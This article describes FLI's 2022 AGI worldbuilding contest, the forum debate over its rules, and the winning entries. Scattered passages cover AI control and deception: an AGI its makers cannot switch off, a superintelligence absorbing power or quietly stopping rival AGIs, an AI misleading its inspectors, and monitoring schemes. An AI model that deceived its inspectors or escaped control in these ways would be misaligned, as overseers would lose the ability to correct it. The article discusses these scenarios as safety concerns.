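# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest

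## What the contest asked for, and the organisers' reasons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for detailed descriptions of a world in 2045 that has artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people would want to live in. AGI here means AI at least as good as a human at every task. Individuals and teams could enter. Each entry, or worldbuild, combined a year-by-year history of the imagined world with short stories, answers to set questions and a piece of art, video or music.

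The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies such as AI and biotechnology. Its stated purpose is to steer them towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks" (Future of Life Institute, *Our mission*). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, whose research includes cosmology and black holes, co-founded the institute in 2014 (Silicon Flatirons, *Anthony Aguirre*). He was its executive vice president when the contest opened (Jones, 2022, *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*). Anna Yelizarova, then a project coordinator at FLI, led the contest. She had a background in computer science and communication, and had helped build virtual worlds for research on how people behave in simulations (Future of Life Institute, *Anna Yelizarova*).

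Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova explained the contest to Lucas Perry, the host of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, on 9 February 2022, about two months before entries closed. The episode, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), is the main record of their reasoning. FLI's launch post, published in January on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, gives the exact rules and a list of goals.

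### Worldbuilding as a method

Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world in enough detail for stories to take place in it. Aguirre's example was Star Wars, whose world has rules: the Force exists, travel faster than light is easy, and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are no better than humans. Within those rules, the makers invented details such as the shape of the warships and the desert planet Tatooine, which has its own politics and society. A viewer who knows the rules would be surprised to see something from Star Trek there. Aguirre thought this consistency lets people feel they could be inside such a world. Hollywood pays people to do worldbuilding, and some universities teach it.

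The Star Wars example may depict a world where AI reached AGI and then stayed at that level, since a robot as good as a person at every task would meet the contest's definition. People began disputing whether that could happen in reality almost as soon as FLI published its rules.

FLI wanted entrants to apply worldbuilding to the real world's future, and to explore the result for its own sake instead of using it as the setting for a film or novel. Each world had to be aspirational, meaning that people would like to live in it, and plausible, in a looser sense than the word often has in discussions of the future. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, the contest's own page, required worlds to be believable and internally consistent, but entrants could choose an improbable path to 2045 because "worldbuilding is not prediction". FLI allowed this freedom so that the worlds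 could be as hopeful as possible.

### The ground rules

Every entry had to accept seven assumptions, which the Future of Life Institute set out in the launch post. In substance they were:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
4. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
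5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
6. There are still problems, but no major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

Yelizarova told Perry that the contest was set in 2045 because most people alive in 2022 could expect to see that year, which makes it easy to imagine. A much more distant setting would let entrants reinvent almost everything, whereas a near date made them keep a good deal of what exists and work out how people got past problems that were already foreseeable. She said FLI might try a later date in another contest. Aguirre's reason for not choosing a nearer date was that people who start from the present tend to make small adjustments to it, while being forced to jump to 2045 frees them to consider how the world could be radically different.

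The rules included AGI because AI is one of FLI's main areas of work and the organisers wanted it to be the major change in every entry. Neither speaker gave a reason for the five-year figure, but it excludes worlds where AGI is about to arrive or arrived only months ago. People in each world must have lived with AGI for some time by 2045, and entrants had to describe the arrangements under which they did so. The organisers had a more practical reason for the rule about sectors, which made room for people who know little about AI. Yelizarova said that someone who works in any other field could imagine AI transforming that field and build an entry around it.

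The remaining rules keep the rest of the world close to the present. Aguirre explained them in the Future of Life Institute episode. The main centres of power in 2022 were the United States, the EU and Asia, especially China, so the organisers kept them. He granted that one could imagine a single world government or many small, decentralised powers, but said they had left both out "just to ground ourselves a little bit". He was slightly more cautious than the written rule about India, Africa and South America, which he described as advancing but not yet quite as central on the world stage. The catastrophes he had in mind were a "COVID 20" that kills half of humanity and a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. One of the organisers, replying to comments under the Future of Life Institute post, described the approach as "varying one thing at a time". If AGI is the only large change,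 a reader can attribute most of what is new in a worldbuild to AGI or to what people did to manage it.

The last rule was essential to a contest about good futures. Aguirre observed that fictional dystopias usually grow out of somebody's attempt at a utopia, and that readers are so used to this that describing a good world without irony takes some adjustment. He found it "almost liberating". He also thought the rule was less demanding than it sounds, because the present world is already "pretty okay" for a lot of people.

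On 21 January, FLI added a note to the launch post explaining that the rules were meant to shift entrants' attention to how, exactly, people might avoid upsets of power, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. On this reading, the rules set the outcome, and entrants had to explain how the world reached it.

That job is harder than the list makes it look, as Aguirre acknowledged. AGI can replace intellectual labour as well as physical labour. Machines could do most jobs, productivity would soar, and inventions would come from AGI directly or from people working with it. Yet the rules describe a world that is still recognisably today's. Aguirre called this "a little bit of tension" and left it to the entrants to resolve. They had to explain how people kept control of AGI and why AGI, once under control, had not completely changed the world. Answering the first question would not settle the second,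 since a perfectly obedient AGI might still upset the balance of power within months. Aguirre wanted entrants to describe the course of events and the technical and social institutions that had made the outcome possible. Some readers of the launch post doubted that any plausible account existed. Aguirre's later study *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute promotes alongside the contest page, is bleak about controlling AI well beyond the human level. It argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

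### The four parts of an entry

The first part was a timeline from 2022 to 2045. For every year, entrants had to give at least two events, such as a new international agreement or institution, and one data point, such as a change in GDP or life expectancy. Judges would mark down timelines that covered fewer than 23 years, and those that covered fewer than ten would be disqualified. A 23-year timeline needed at least 46 events and 23 data points, so entrants could not easily skip the difficult years in the middle.

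Entrants also had to write two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in 2045 in the life of a person anywhere in the world. Both stories could follow the same person.

The third part consisted of answers to 14 questions, most with a limit of 250 words. The first started from the premises that AGI carries serious risks and that humans in the entrant's world are still alive. Entrants had to explain how that world had "ensured that AGI has remained safe and controlled, at least so far". Another question was "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" Entrants also had to describe whether AI capability is concentrated in one dominant system, shared by a few, or spread across many of similar strength. One question, with a limit of 500 words, was where national decision-making power lies in the United States, the EU and China, and how AI has changed that.

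Other questions had little to do with AI. FLI asked whether wealth was more or less equally spread than in 2022, by how much, and how that had come about. It asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, a new social institution, an important technology other than AI, and a trend in how people find fulfilment. In two questions, it asked which rights in the United Nations declaration on human rights people respected more than in 2022 and which less, once for the United States and once for a country of the entrant's choice. These questions made it hard to submit a world where everything had improved.

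The last requirement was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a video or music. Pieces with a running time could last at most five minutes. Yelizarova's reason was that the rest of the entry was already in writing. Several commenters on the Future of Life Institute post felt they could write an entry but not illustrate one, and one of them planned to keep prompting an online image generator until it produced something decent. Another commenter defended the rule, arguing that written fiction alone does not draw most people in.

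The four parts had to fit together. FLI suggested, for instance, that the stories mention institutions or technologies from the answers. An institution that an entrant proposed in a 250-word answer could then have a founding date in the timeline and a role in a character's day. An idea that looks sensible in the abstract may look less sensible with those details added.

### The case for imagining good futures

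Perry asked why such an exercise mattered, given humanity's record of rushing into new technologies wherever economic incentives lead. Aguirre compared societies to people. A person with long-term goals for a career or a family will probably not achieve them exactly as first imagined, but will end up closer to them than someone who gets up each morning and goes through "some random set of motions". Societies can have goals too, he said, but have lately had fewer of them. He thought it disempowering and mistaken to talk, as people do, as if capitalism and technology will take their own course and everyone else has to accept the result, because societies make decisions that have consequences.

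Aguirre regarded avoiding disaster as an essential goal, but it gives no direction beyond survival. He drew a comparison with parents, who imagine every possible accident to protect their children. Parents who imagined nothing else would be poor ones, since they would never consider their children's opportunities or weigh a risk against a benefit. He hoped the contest would produce some goals for two decades ahead, each with an account of what would have to happen first, so that people could start on the early steps now.

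The analogy is weakest on who does the steering. A person who settles on a goal can act on it, but a society contains many people who want different things, and competing companies or governments may be unable to act even on a picture they all like. Aguirre gave no example of a society that had steered by such a picture. Yelizarova addressed part of the difficulty when she said that just agreeing on a desirable future would be a huge challenge. This was one reason the organisers invited such a wide range of people. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) listed economists, AI researchers, filmmakers and science fiction enthusiasts, among others. Yelizarova said FLI was not pushing for any particular future and wanted people to hear one another out.

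Her own main argument was that it is much harder to imagine a hopeful future than to imagine what can go wrong, because a detailed picture of a good future has to include answers to some of the most pressing problems of the present. A dystopia can follow the consequences of a single failure, but a description of a good 2045 has to explain how people dealt with AI, pandemics and rivalry between great powers, and attempting this is useful even if the resulting world never comes about. The argument depends on entrants giving real answers rather than assuming that the problems turned out to be mild.

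Aguirre also believed that concrete detail brings out questions that abstract thinking misses. A forecaster can predict that the world of 2045 will have self-driving cars and leave it at that, but a writer whose character gets into one has to decide who owns it, what happens if she has been drinking, and whether it spies on her. Each decision involves some law, business model or habit that the forecaster had no reason to consider. This is the best supported of the organisers' arguments, because Aguirre could point to an example. He credited a 2019 FLI worldbuilding meeting with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest.

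Both speakers worried about how constant exposure to dystopia affects people. Yelizarova said it is in films and books and "everywhere", and believed that it affects how people see the world. She thought people would be more willing to work for the future if they had a better relationship to it. She wanted to tell them that there is something worth having if they work hard and tackle the problems, and she distinguished this message from complacency. Her claims about psychology are reasonable guesses, but she offered no evidence for them. Gloomy stories can also spur people to act, and she herself said that storytelling is a powerful way to convince people that certain risks are real.

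### FLI's four goals

In the launch post, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the contest as a way to correct the common view of it as an organisation that deals with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. FLI described reducing these threats as only half of its mission. The contest came largely from the other half, using technology to benefit life. FLI then named four goals.

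First, FLI hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future. One contest was unlikely to do that on a large scale, so FLI was still considering other steps, such as working with screenwriters and film makers on fiction based on the winning worlds and publishing some of the stories in prominent outlets.

FLI also wanted ideas for its policy work and for projects to run or fund. The answers on arms races and on keeping AGI safe were the obvious source, and FLI said it might investigate a promising proposal and then advocate for it.

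FLI also used the contest to find collaborators outside its existing network. It welcomed technical and policy people, but was particularly short of artists and writers.

The last goal was better messaging. FLI argued that someone who wants the public to take a danger seriously will naturally describe it vividly, as dystopian films do. But the more easily people can picture an outcome, the more they respond to its mere possibility and the less to its probability. They may adopt an "all-or-nothing" attitude and turn against the technology altogether. The usual remedy is to follow the warning with two more messages, one about solutions and one about benefits. FLI insisted that the message about solutions is not enough, because hearing that much can be done to make a bad outcome less likely gives people no reason to accept any risk. Only the good that the technology might bring can give them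 a reason, and few people had worked out what that good would be in the case of AGI. FLI hoped to take material for the message about benefits from the winning worlds.

The argument suits people who are weighing a technology's risks against its benefits and have heard only about the risks. It is less useful to someone who believes that AGI would probably end in disaster. That person is concerned only with how large the risk is, and an attractive picture of 2045 is irrelevant to that unless it includes a credible account of how people reduced the risk.

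## The objection that the rules ruled out any realistic future

Most of the argument about the ground rules took place in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Several commenters liked the idea of a contest and objected only to combining AGI with a recognisable world, but a user called Czynski objected to nearly all of it. Aguirre answered some of the criticism. The longest defence came from Jackson Wagner, who had no part in running the contest but later wrote in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that he was a contestant.

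### Five years of AGI in a familiar world

One early commenter could not reconcile the rule that AGI has existed for at least five years with the rule that AI is transforming the world one sector at a time. This person strongly expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI. At about the same time, they expected a technological singularity, meaning progress so fast that nobody can foresee what life will be like afterward. On that view, the singularity is already over by 2045, when the contest's stories are set, and a story about an uneasy balance between the United States, the EU and China cannot be plausible. Another commenter feared that the stories would teach readers wrong assumptions. A third found it strange that AGI would cause no surprising upset in power.

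Aguirre (aaguirre on the forum) took partial responsibility for the combination. He said FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". He granted that the rules were arguably conservative about what AGI would do, but said a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, then put the chance of a gap of more than five years between AGI and superintelligence at about 20%. He added that superintelligence did not have to mean a singularity. The organisers were varying one thing at a time, and were not claiming that such a world was the most likely. He said later contests might start from more radical assumptions.

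One commenter doubted the Metaculus figure, expecting such forecasts to be basically random because a bet on a distant event ties up a forecaster's credit for years. The commenter added that people who expect a singularity would have even less reason to take part, since points on a website would be worthless afterwards. Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, replied that it is not a prediction market and that its forecasters have no assets to tie up. The commenter checked and conceded this, but had also pointed out that the site was less than ten years old, so nobody on it could have a track record on questions that take decades to resolve.

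A participant in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was harsher and saw no evidence that crowd forecasts work at all over such periods for an unprecedented event. The discussion also mentions Metaculus forecasts that put the first general AI in 2038 and superintelligence only about ten months later. A central estimate of ten months is compatible with a 20% chance of more than 60 months, so forecasters thought the contest's gap was possible but a much shorter one was more likely.

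A one-in-five chance is more than enough for a contest that let entrants choose an improbable path. But the Metaculus figure covers only the length of the gap. Entrants' scenarios also had to avoid a major war and keep the balance of power intact during those years.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, defended the rule that AGI has existed for five years. He agreed that the rules are a problem for anyone confident in a very fast takeoff. For everyone else, he argued, "AGI" is vague enough that an entrant could apply it to the AI of, say, seven years before the singularity. The story would then take place two years before the singularity, in a society that had lived with AGI for five years. Czynski objected in *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies* that even a slow takeoff would look nothing like the contest's world, and Shah replied with some arithmetic.

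Shah started from an influential definition of slow takeoff, under which the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year. He called this roughly double the current rate, although it is about triple if the world economy normally grows by 3%. He assumed that growth reaches 9% halfway through the eight-year doubling and dated AGI to that moment. The eight-year doubling then has four years left, so the two-year doubling ends six years after AGI. The singularity comes later still, after the start of a half-year doubling.

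If growth is steady within each doubling, and the two-year doubling follows at once, the same assumptions give the size of the economy in the contest's year:

| Time since AGI | Annual growth | Size of the economy (AGI's arrival = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 9% | 1.0 |
| 4 years | jumps from 9% to 41% | 1.4 |
| 5 years (2045, if AGI came in 2040) | 41% | 2.0 |
| 6 years | 41%, about to rise again | 2.8 |

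The five years fit, but the balance of power might not hold. Czynski answered that even an eight-year doubling would cause massive disruption in world politics, and the table supports that. A bloc that entered the 41% phase one year before its rivals would gain almost 30% on them in that year alone, so the United States, the EU and China would have to speed up at nearly the same time. An entrant could write that into their world, but would have to invent a reason for it, such as a treaty on sharing the technology.

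Czynski also thought an eight-year doubling was implausible once AI could improve itself. Czynski expected takeoff to last months in that case, and probably only weeks, and said the contest's scenario amounted to "no takeoff at all". Aguirre replied that he did not think economically transformative AI would bring a singularity or a catastrophe within five years in every plausible world, and that probabilities here are very hard to assign. Czynski answered that the objection required only that AI drastically change virtually every sector within five years, which would make "sector by sector" false.

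The main point in dispute is therefore how much AI can speed up its own development, and the contest's definition of AGI does not help Shah's case. It requires AI to be at least as good as humans at every task, which includes AI research. Such a system would probably raise growth to more than 9% unless something else, such as a chip shortage or a deliberate policy, held it back.

One of Czynski's supporting arguments has become less convincing. Czynski argued that the rules assume the economist Robin Hanson's view of AI, in which progress comes in small steps, developers borrow from one another, and many AGIs of similar strength appear together. Czynski considered this implausible on the grounds that most major achievements in machine learning had come from one company, DeepMind. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was already a clear exception in 2022, and several companies have since competed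 to build the most advanced models. That competition makes a single dominant developer less likely, but it doesn't show that progress after AGI would be slow.

### Easy mode

In a comment under the Future of Life Institute's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, worried about how entrants would meet the requirement for a good future, though he didn't object to the requirement itself. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things people can hardly influence, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend) and whether smaller accidents give warning of a large one. An entrant who needs a happy ending will be tempted to assume what is most convenient about each of these instead of what is most probable, which Kokotajlo called playing on "easy mode".

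He compared the contest to an imaginary one held in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Entrants would describe a virus that spreads less easily and kills fewer people, masks and vaccines that work better than the real ones, and a public that complies more readily with lockdowns. A government that relied on these stories would plan for a milder disease, and might order lockdowns strict enough to do economic and psychological damage but too lax to control the virus.

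Kokotajlo proposed telling entrants to begin with a realistic future and then describe actions that would steer it somewhere good. The actions could be extremely hard to carry out, because people can still aim at something difficult. He wanted judges to mark down entries that reached a good outcome by wishful thinking, and he considered it even more important to warn anyone who planned to act on the winning visions.

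Aguirre "totally" agreed that the interesting cases are those where things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck". Any good outcome would probably involve some luck, but luck is less useful to study. He said FLI would think about adjusting the rules, but in its note of 21 January FLI did not tell entrants to keep takeoff speed or alignment difficulty realistic.

Such an instruction would have been hard to apply. The COVID example is clear because everyone now knows roughly how infectious the virus was, but the commenters under FLI's post could not agree on whether takeoff would last weeks or years. Judges would have had to pick a side before they could say who was on easy mode. A workable version would have required entrants to state their assumptions and say what would happen if they were wrong.

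Wagner, who had defended the rules, called the objection fair. He expected entrants to dismiss alignment by writing that it had turned out to be surprisingly easy. He later returned to the thread as a finalist and reported that many of the stories were gloomier than he had expected, but that the gloom was mostly about large corporations and the climate rather than alignment. He added that many contestants did not seem to realise alignment was difficult. This is one reader's impression, but he liked the contest and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. If he was right, Kokotajlo had identified the correct weakness but only part of its cause, because entrants who did not know alignment was hard needed no incentive to write that it was easy.

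Wagner admitted that his own entry was partly on easy mode. It made the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless, whereas he thought it was a long shot that would take many people's hard work. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work. By Kokotajlo's standard, the institutions are legitimate because people can choose to build them. The flaw is that the story leaves out the effort, which anyone trying to copy the plan would most need to know about.

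### Whether a tame future misleads people

Czynski went further than Kokotajlo and called the contest harmful whatever the entrants did. Czynski argued that any world that followed the rules would look normal, which was the least realistic kind of future. If FLI endorsed such a world, it would be lying to the public and perhaps, more dangerously, to itself. Czynski urged entrants to break the rules and describe a plausible world.

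The objection drew on *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. "Eutopia" here means a future that would actually be good, rather than one that only sounds good. Yudkowsky argues that even someone as forward-looking as Benjamin Franklin would find much of the present shocking, although people today think life has improved since his time. By the same reasoning, a much better future should frighten people alive now, and an imagined future that seems comfortable is probably just the present with minor improvements.

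Wagner first answered that the contest concerned 2045, not the final state of civilisation. People who had solved alignment would probably ask their AGI to take them towards eutopia slowly, so that they could enjoy and adjust to the improvements. He also argued that a really good future must have some honest description that conveys why it is good. Otherwise its supporters could only stay silent, invent a pleasant substitute, or describe it so frighteningly that everybody rejected it. Telling the American founders that people would one day sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged factory food would be accurate but would mislead them about whether life had improved. Wagner also noted that Yudkowsky's essay belonged to a series that mostly described utopias positively.

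Czynski denied that an honest and appealing description must exist, arguing that no law of nature guarantees that present-day language can convey what is good about the lives of beings very different from us. This is a reasonable point about the distant future, but it is weaker for a date 23 years away. Kokotajlo, who had at first supported the charge of propaganda, said he agreed with Wagner's distinction.

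The two also disagreed about whether a slow approach was possible. Wagner imagined inventing a perfectly aligned superintelligence and asking it for 15% economic growth a year for 30 years, with some discreet persuasion to prevent big wars. Czynski replied that growth on that scale alone would transform world politics, and that a second or third developer with different goals would soon build an AGI and wreck the arrangement. Another commenter, Robert Kralisch, thought a true AGI could quietly stop its rivals from appearing. Czynski's point about growth is the stronger of his two. At 15% a year, the economy doubles about every five years and is 66 times larger after 30, a pace most people would consider fast.

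Kokotajlo asked in a comment on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) post whether FLI would accept a much looser reading of the rules. In his version, all real power lies with an AGI that follows human wishes. It already has mature technology but releases it gradually to avoid shocking people. The United States, the EU and China still matter because humans want them to, and people gradually delegate more decisions to governments in Africa and South America as well. Wagner thought this was exactly the sort of work FLI was looking for, and Aguirre said he agreed with most of Wagner's comment. So the rules were looser than the critics had assumed, although under this reading the balance of power is close to ceremonial, because the AGI maintains it and could end it.

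Wagner's most important argument was that a story can be a useful goal even if it is unlikely. If AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of any good outcome, a writer would do nothing wrong by describing a good one. A story about an outcome with a probability of 0.001% might mislead readers by making it look more likely than it is. Yet every very ambitious technology company begins with an improbable and overly specific plan. Wagner's example was a company that starts with a privately built rocket, moves on to cargo contracts and satellite internet, and ends with settlements on Mars. He saw FLI as choosing a goal that most people could accept and leaving entrants to find the most plausible route to it.

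The comparison works only for plans whose unlikely steps are up to the people carrying them out. A rocket company can work harder on its engines, but it cannot plan on weaker gravity. Kokotajlo drew the same distinction, which also partly answers Czynski's complaint that fiction is bad evidence for choosing projects. A story in which a treaty prevents an arms race is no evidence that the treaty would work, but it can introduce someone to the idea. The danger Czynski saw would arise if FLI advocated for such a policy without investigating it first, or if every entry relied on the same convenient assumption so that nobody noticed it.

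### The five-year gap seen from late 2026

The rules put the arrival of AGI in 2040 at the latest. That was close to the Metaculus estimate of 2038, but forecasts have since moved earlier. The medians on two Metaculus questions about AGI were later around 2027 and 2032. In a comment written after the contest and collected in *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about four years. A guest interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez said that the leaders of companies trying to build AI that is superhuman across the board talk as if they feel a couple of years away from it. Those leaders have an interest in sounding confident, and other researchers still expect a much longer wait, but 2040 now looks like a late date for AGI.

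AI has also advanced faster than forecasts from the year of the contest predicted. In a forecasting tournament held in the summer of 2022, even a prediction at the high end put the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030 at only $250 million. Kokotajlo thought this far too low, noting that Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing power. His own record is better. His 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was "almost exactly right" according to a later co-author of his on the Dwarkesh Podcast, though a co-author is not a neutral judge. The tournament result is a reason to be wary of defending the rules with crowd forecasts from 2022.

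An earlier AGI makes the original objection stronger. An entrant who dated AGI to 2030 would have to keep the world recognisable for 15 years instead of five. On the tightest version of Shah's schedule, the two-year doubling would end by 2036, nine years before the story takes place. Unless AI happened to stop improving at a level that left the world recognisable, somebody would have to hold it back deliberately for most of that time. The contest asked how people kept AGI safe and controlled, and the answer would then largely be about how they agreed to go slowly and made the agreement last.

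Aguirre has since argued against building AGI under present conditions. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed that governments prevent the development of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, partly by limiting computing power, and that developers instead build powerful AI tools that remain under human control. A later creative contest named after the essay offered more than $100,000 for digital media about the existential risk from AI. His study *Control Inversion* also counts against Kokotajlo's loose reading of the rules, which depends on an all-powerful AGI that keeps deferring to humans. These views are consistent with Aguirre's 2022 claim, which was only that a good world with AGI was imaginable, but they put him much closer to the commenters who doubted that such a world was likely.

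Kokotajlo and several colleagues later wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario whose aim was the opposite of FLI's. "We also want to be right", one of them told the Dwarkesh Podcast, while admitting that such forecasts usually end in total humiliation. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year, so it would have had no chance as a contest entry. Its two endings share the same history until people decide whether to race ahead or slow down. This is close to what Kokotajlo had recommended to FLI, because the endings diverge at a choice.

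## How entries were judged, and the worlds that won

Despite the dispute over its rules, the contest drew about 500 registrations, according to The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research organisation that entered a team. Entries took a lot of work, and 144 groups had finished one by the deadline of 15 April 2022. The Future of Life Institute counted 352 people from 44 countries in those groups.

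### Judging and prizes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 20 finalists in May and invited public comments that the judges could use in ranking them. In its launch post, FLI had planned a month for comments and results on 15 June. It announced the winners on 30 June instead, which gave the public about six weeks to comment.

Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, described an extensive process of screening, reviewing and judging. In the newsletter, the launch post and the contest page, FLI did not name the judges or explain how they weighed plausibility against appeal. The choice of winner suggests that they did not require a familiar world.

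Under the launch post's rules, the winner would receive $20,000. Two entries would each get $10,000 for second place, five would get $2,000 for third, and ten would get $1,000 for fourth. Judges could add up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each. The 20 finalists were therefore competing for 18 ranked prizes, and up to ten of them could place fourth.

Teams received larger prizes than individuals. A five-person team's prize doubled, so a first prize of $20,000 became $40,000, or $8,000 each. Someone working alone still earned more for the same prize, but the bonus reduced how much each person lost by sharing. The listed prizes, including the discretionary ones, add up to $70,000. Doubling that gives $140,000, the maximum purse that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022).

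FLI later made a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, about the "eight winning entries", which matches the one first, two second and five third prizes it had planned. "To Light" came first, and "Peace Through Prophecy" and "Core Central" came second. FLI's show notes also give second place to "Crossing Points", but the host, Guillaume Riesen, introduces it in the episode itself as a third-place winner. He is probably right, since only two second prizes were planned. The other four third-place worlds were "AI for the People", "Hall of Mirrors", "Computing Counsel" and "Digital Nations", a Kenyan team's entry that featured in the fourth episode.

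### "To Light"

Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand, worked alone and won first prize. He calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer" and had studied logic, computation and linguistics. In a forum post he referred to his entry as "Bridging Demonstration".

Complaints about the ground rules attracted Yass to the contest. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on his world, he recalled others explaining that the requirements were hard, or even impossible, to meet. "They had a really good point, but there were holes in it", he said, and he thought he could get through them.

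He shared much of the critics' view of AI. He expected that people training ever more powerful systems would at some point suddenly produce one that made its own plans and acted on them. Its makers would be weaker than the system and unable to switch it off, so they would have only one chance to get its goals right. He also thought AGI would probably follow self-driving cars by about four years, with no long period of roughly human-level robots in between.

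His plan starts from the idea that governments will not give up an arms race because of abstract arguments, but might do so if somebody showed them the danger. He called the method "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory", or "demoncatting" for short. It has four steps:

1. Before AGI exists, researchers develop tools for finding where an AI system stores its knowledge and for translating the format. They look first for facts that any system familiar with the world must represent, such as the sky being blue and above the land, and work outwards from there.
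2. They find the process by which the system puts questions to itself, and use it to put their own.
3. They ask what the system expects to happen if they release it. One of Yass's examples was whether, a hundred years after the system gained unmonitored internet access, anything like humans would still be living anywhere like the Earth.
4. If the answer is alarming, they take it to world leaders.

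At that point, the evidence of danger comes from an existing machine's own forecast rather than from a theory about future machines. The method does not have to work every time, because a few clear results could frighten governments into cooperating.

In the story, AI developers first coordinate among themselves, and alignment researchers publish a free toolkit for the tests. Governments then join a global alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, and every advanced AI laboratory must belong to it. The alliance's researchers meet in secure virtual spaces to build a safe AGI. Virtual reality has helped make this possible. By 2037 its average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, wearing what look like ordinary glasses, and can meet someone from a rival organisation as easily as a colleague. Yass wondered whether an arms race would be possible under those conditions.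 That seems too hopeful, since AI companies whose employees live in the same city already compete fiercely.

By 2045 the alliance has succeeded. Drones shaped like doves hand out free Brightmoss, an AI-designed pill that is a kind of living organism, gets rid of most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also undergo "tempering", Yass's version of mind uploading, which moves a person's mind into a sturdier form. He had no concrete idea how that would work and did not think anyone could know yet. Everyone holds an equal share of humanity's future resources and has excellent financial advice, which Yass hoped would keep wealth equal without further redistribution. Some people live in vast structures around the sun. The AGI has absorbed every human's wishes so thoroughly that it hands control back and stops being a separate agent.

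The main remaining problem is that some people refuse the pill and die. One story is set in a screen-free retreat whose residents name the pill after a flesh-eating fungus. Yass thought a good future had to accommodate such people, but he considered each of their deaths a tragedy.

Riesen called this one of the most complete transformations among the entries. A world with free near-immortality and colonies around the sun is very different from the recognisable 2045 that critics thought the rules required. The judges evidently read the rules loosely, as Aguirre had when he accepted Kokotajlo's version of them.

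### What Yass doubted

Yass wrote an appendix to the entry about risks he had thought it irresponsible to discuss in a piece for the general public. He explained that the entry had at first accidentally implied that his method was a reliable test of alignment. FLI let him correct this. A system that expects inspection might mislead its inspectors, and Yass did not know how to prevent that.

The test could also raise false alarms. If an AI forecasts that the number of human bodies will fall sharply, it may be planning to kill people, or it may expect them to choose a different form, as they do in Yass's own 2045. The method relies on questions in simple physical terms, and Yass could not think of one that would distinguish a terrible upheaval from a wonderful one. He therefore chose the word "cataclysmic" over "catastrophic", because he feared that leaders who learned to forbid every drastic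 change would rule out the best futures along with the worst. He was also unsure that researchers could read an AI's knowledge at all.

Other doubts concerned politics. In the timeline, delegates need only a week of relaxed discussion to agree on how to combine the preferences of all humanity. Yass wrote that he "never stopped laughing" when he reread that line. He had made the agreement quick because he did not want to publish a prophecy of endless conflict that might help cause it. He also thought he had been overconfident that a simple procedure could combine everyone's wishes, since a few people might want to make others suffer or even destroy humanity.

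He told the Future of Life Institute that people probably could not build the alliance yet, and that most of his story was about what would have to happen first. He had seen no solution to the geopolitical problem before the contest, but afterwards he believed he had a possible one, with no guarantee that it would work.

### One system or a thousand

The winners disagreed widely about how to keep AGI safe and how many systems there would be. Five of their worlds show the range:

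| World | AGI systems | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| To Light | One, which merges with humanity | Inspection before release, then a joint global project |
| Core Central | One, with many branches | Analysis of its intentions and permanent monitoring |
| Hall of Mirrors | One, in quarantine | Almost no contact with the outside world |
| Crossing Points | A small number, very costly to run | Regulation by a UN consortium |
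| Digital Nations | More than 1,000 | A humanlike upbringing |

"Core Central" won second prize and had seven authors, the largest winning team. They worked at two neighbouring research centres in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and announced the prize in an item on CSER's site, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the entry, John Burden, one of the seven, compared their AGI to an octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. A central system oversees branches for health, education, the economy and particular continents, and the branches make many decisions themselves because signals between distant computers take too long. Burden preferred a single AGI because two might disagree slightly about what is good for people, and humanity could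 be caught in a struggle over which of them helps it best.

The team's AGI has an architecture modelled on the connections in a human brain. After several early scares, researchers develop "intent analysis", a way to find out what the system is trying to do and how. Burden illustrated the need for it with a fictional program that enforces music copyright and erases songs from people's memories. The program's goal sounds harmless, so only its plan would have revealed the danger. An organisation of 10,000 people, assisted by parts of the AI, then watches for branches that drift from their purpose.

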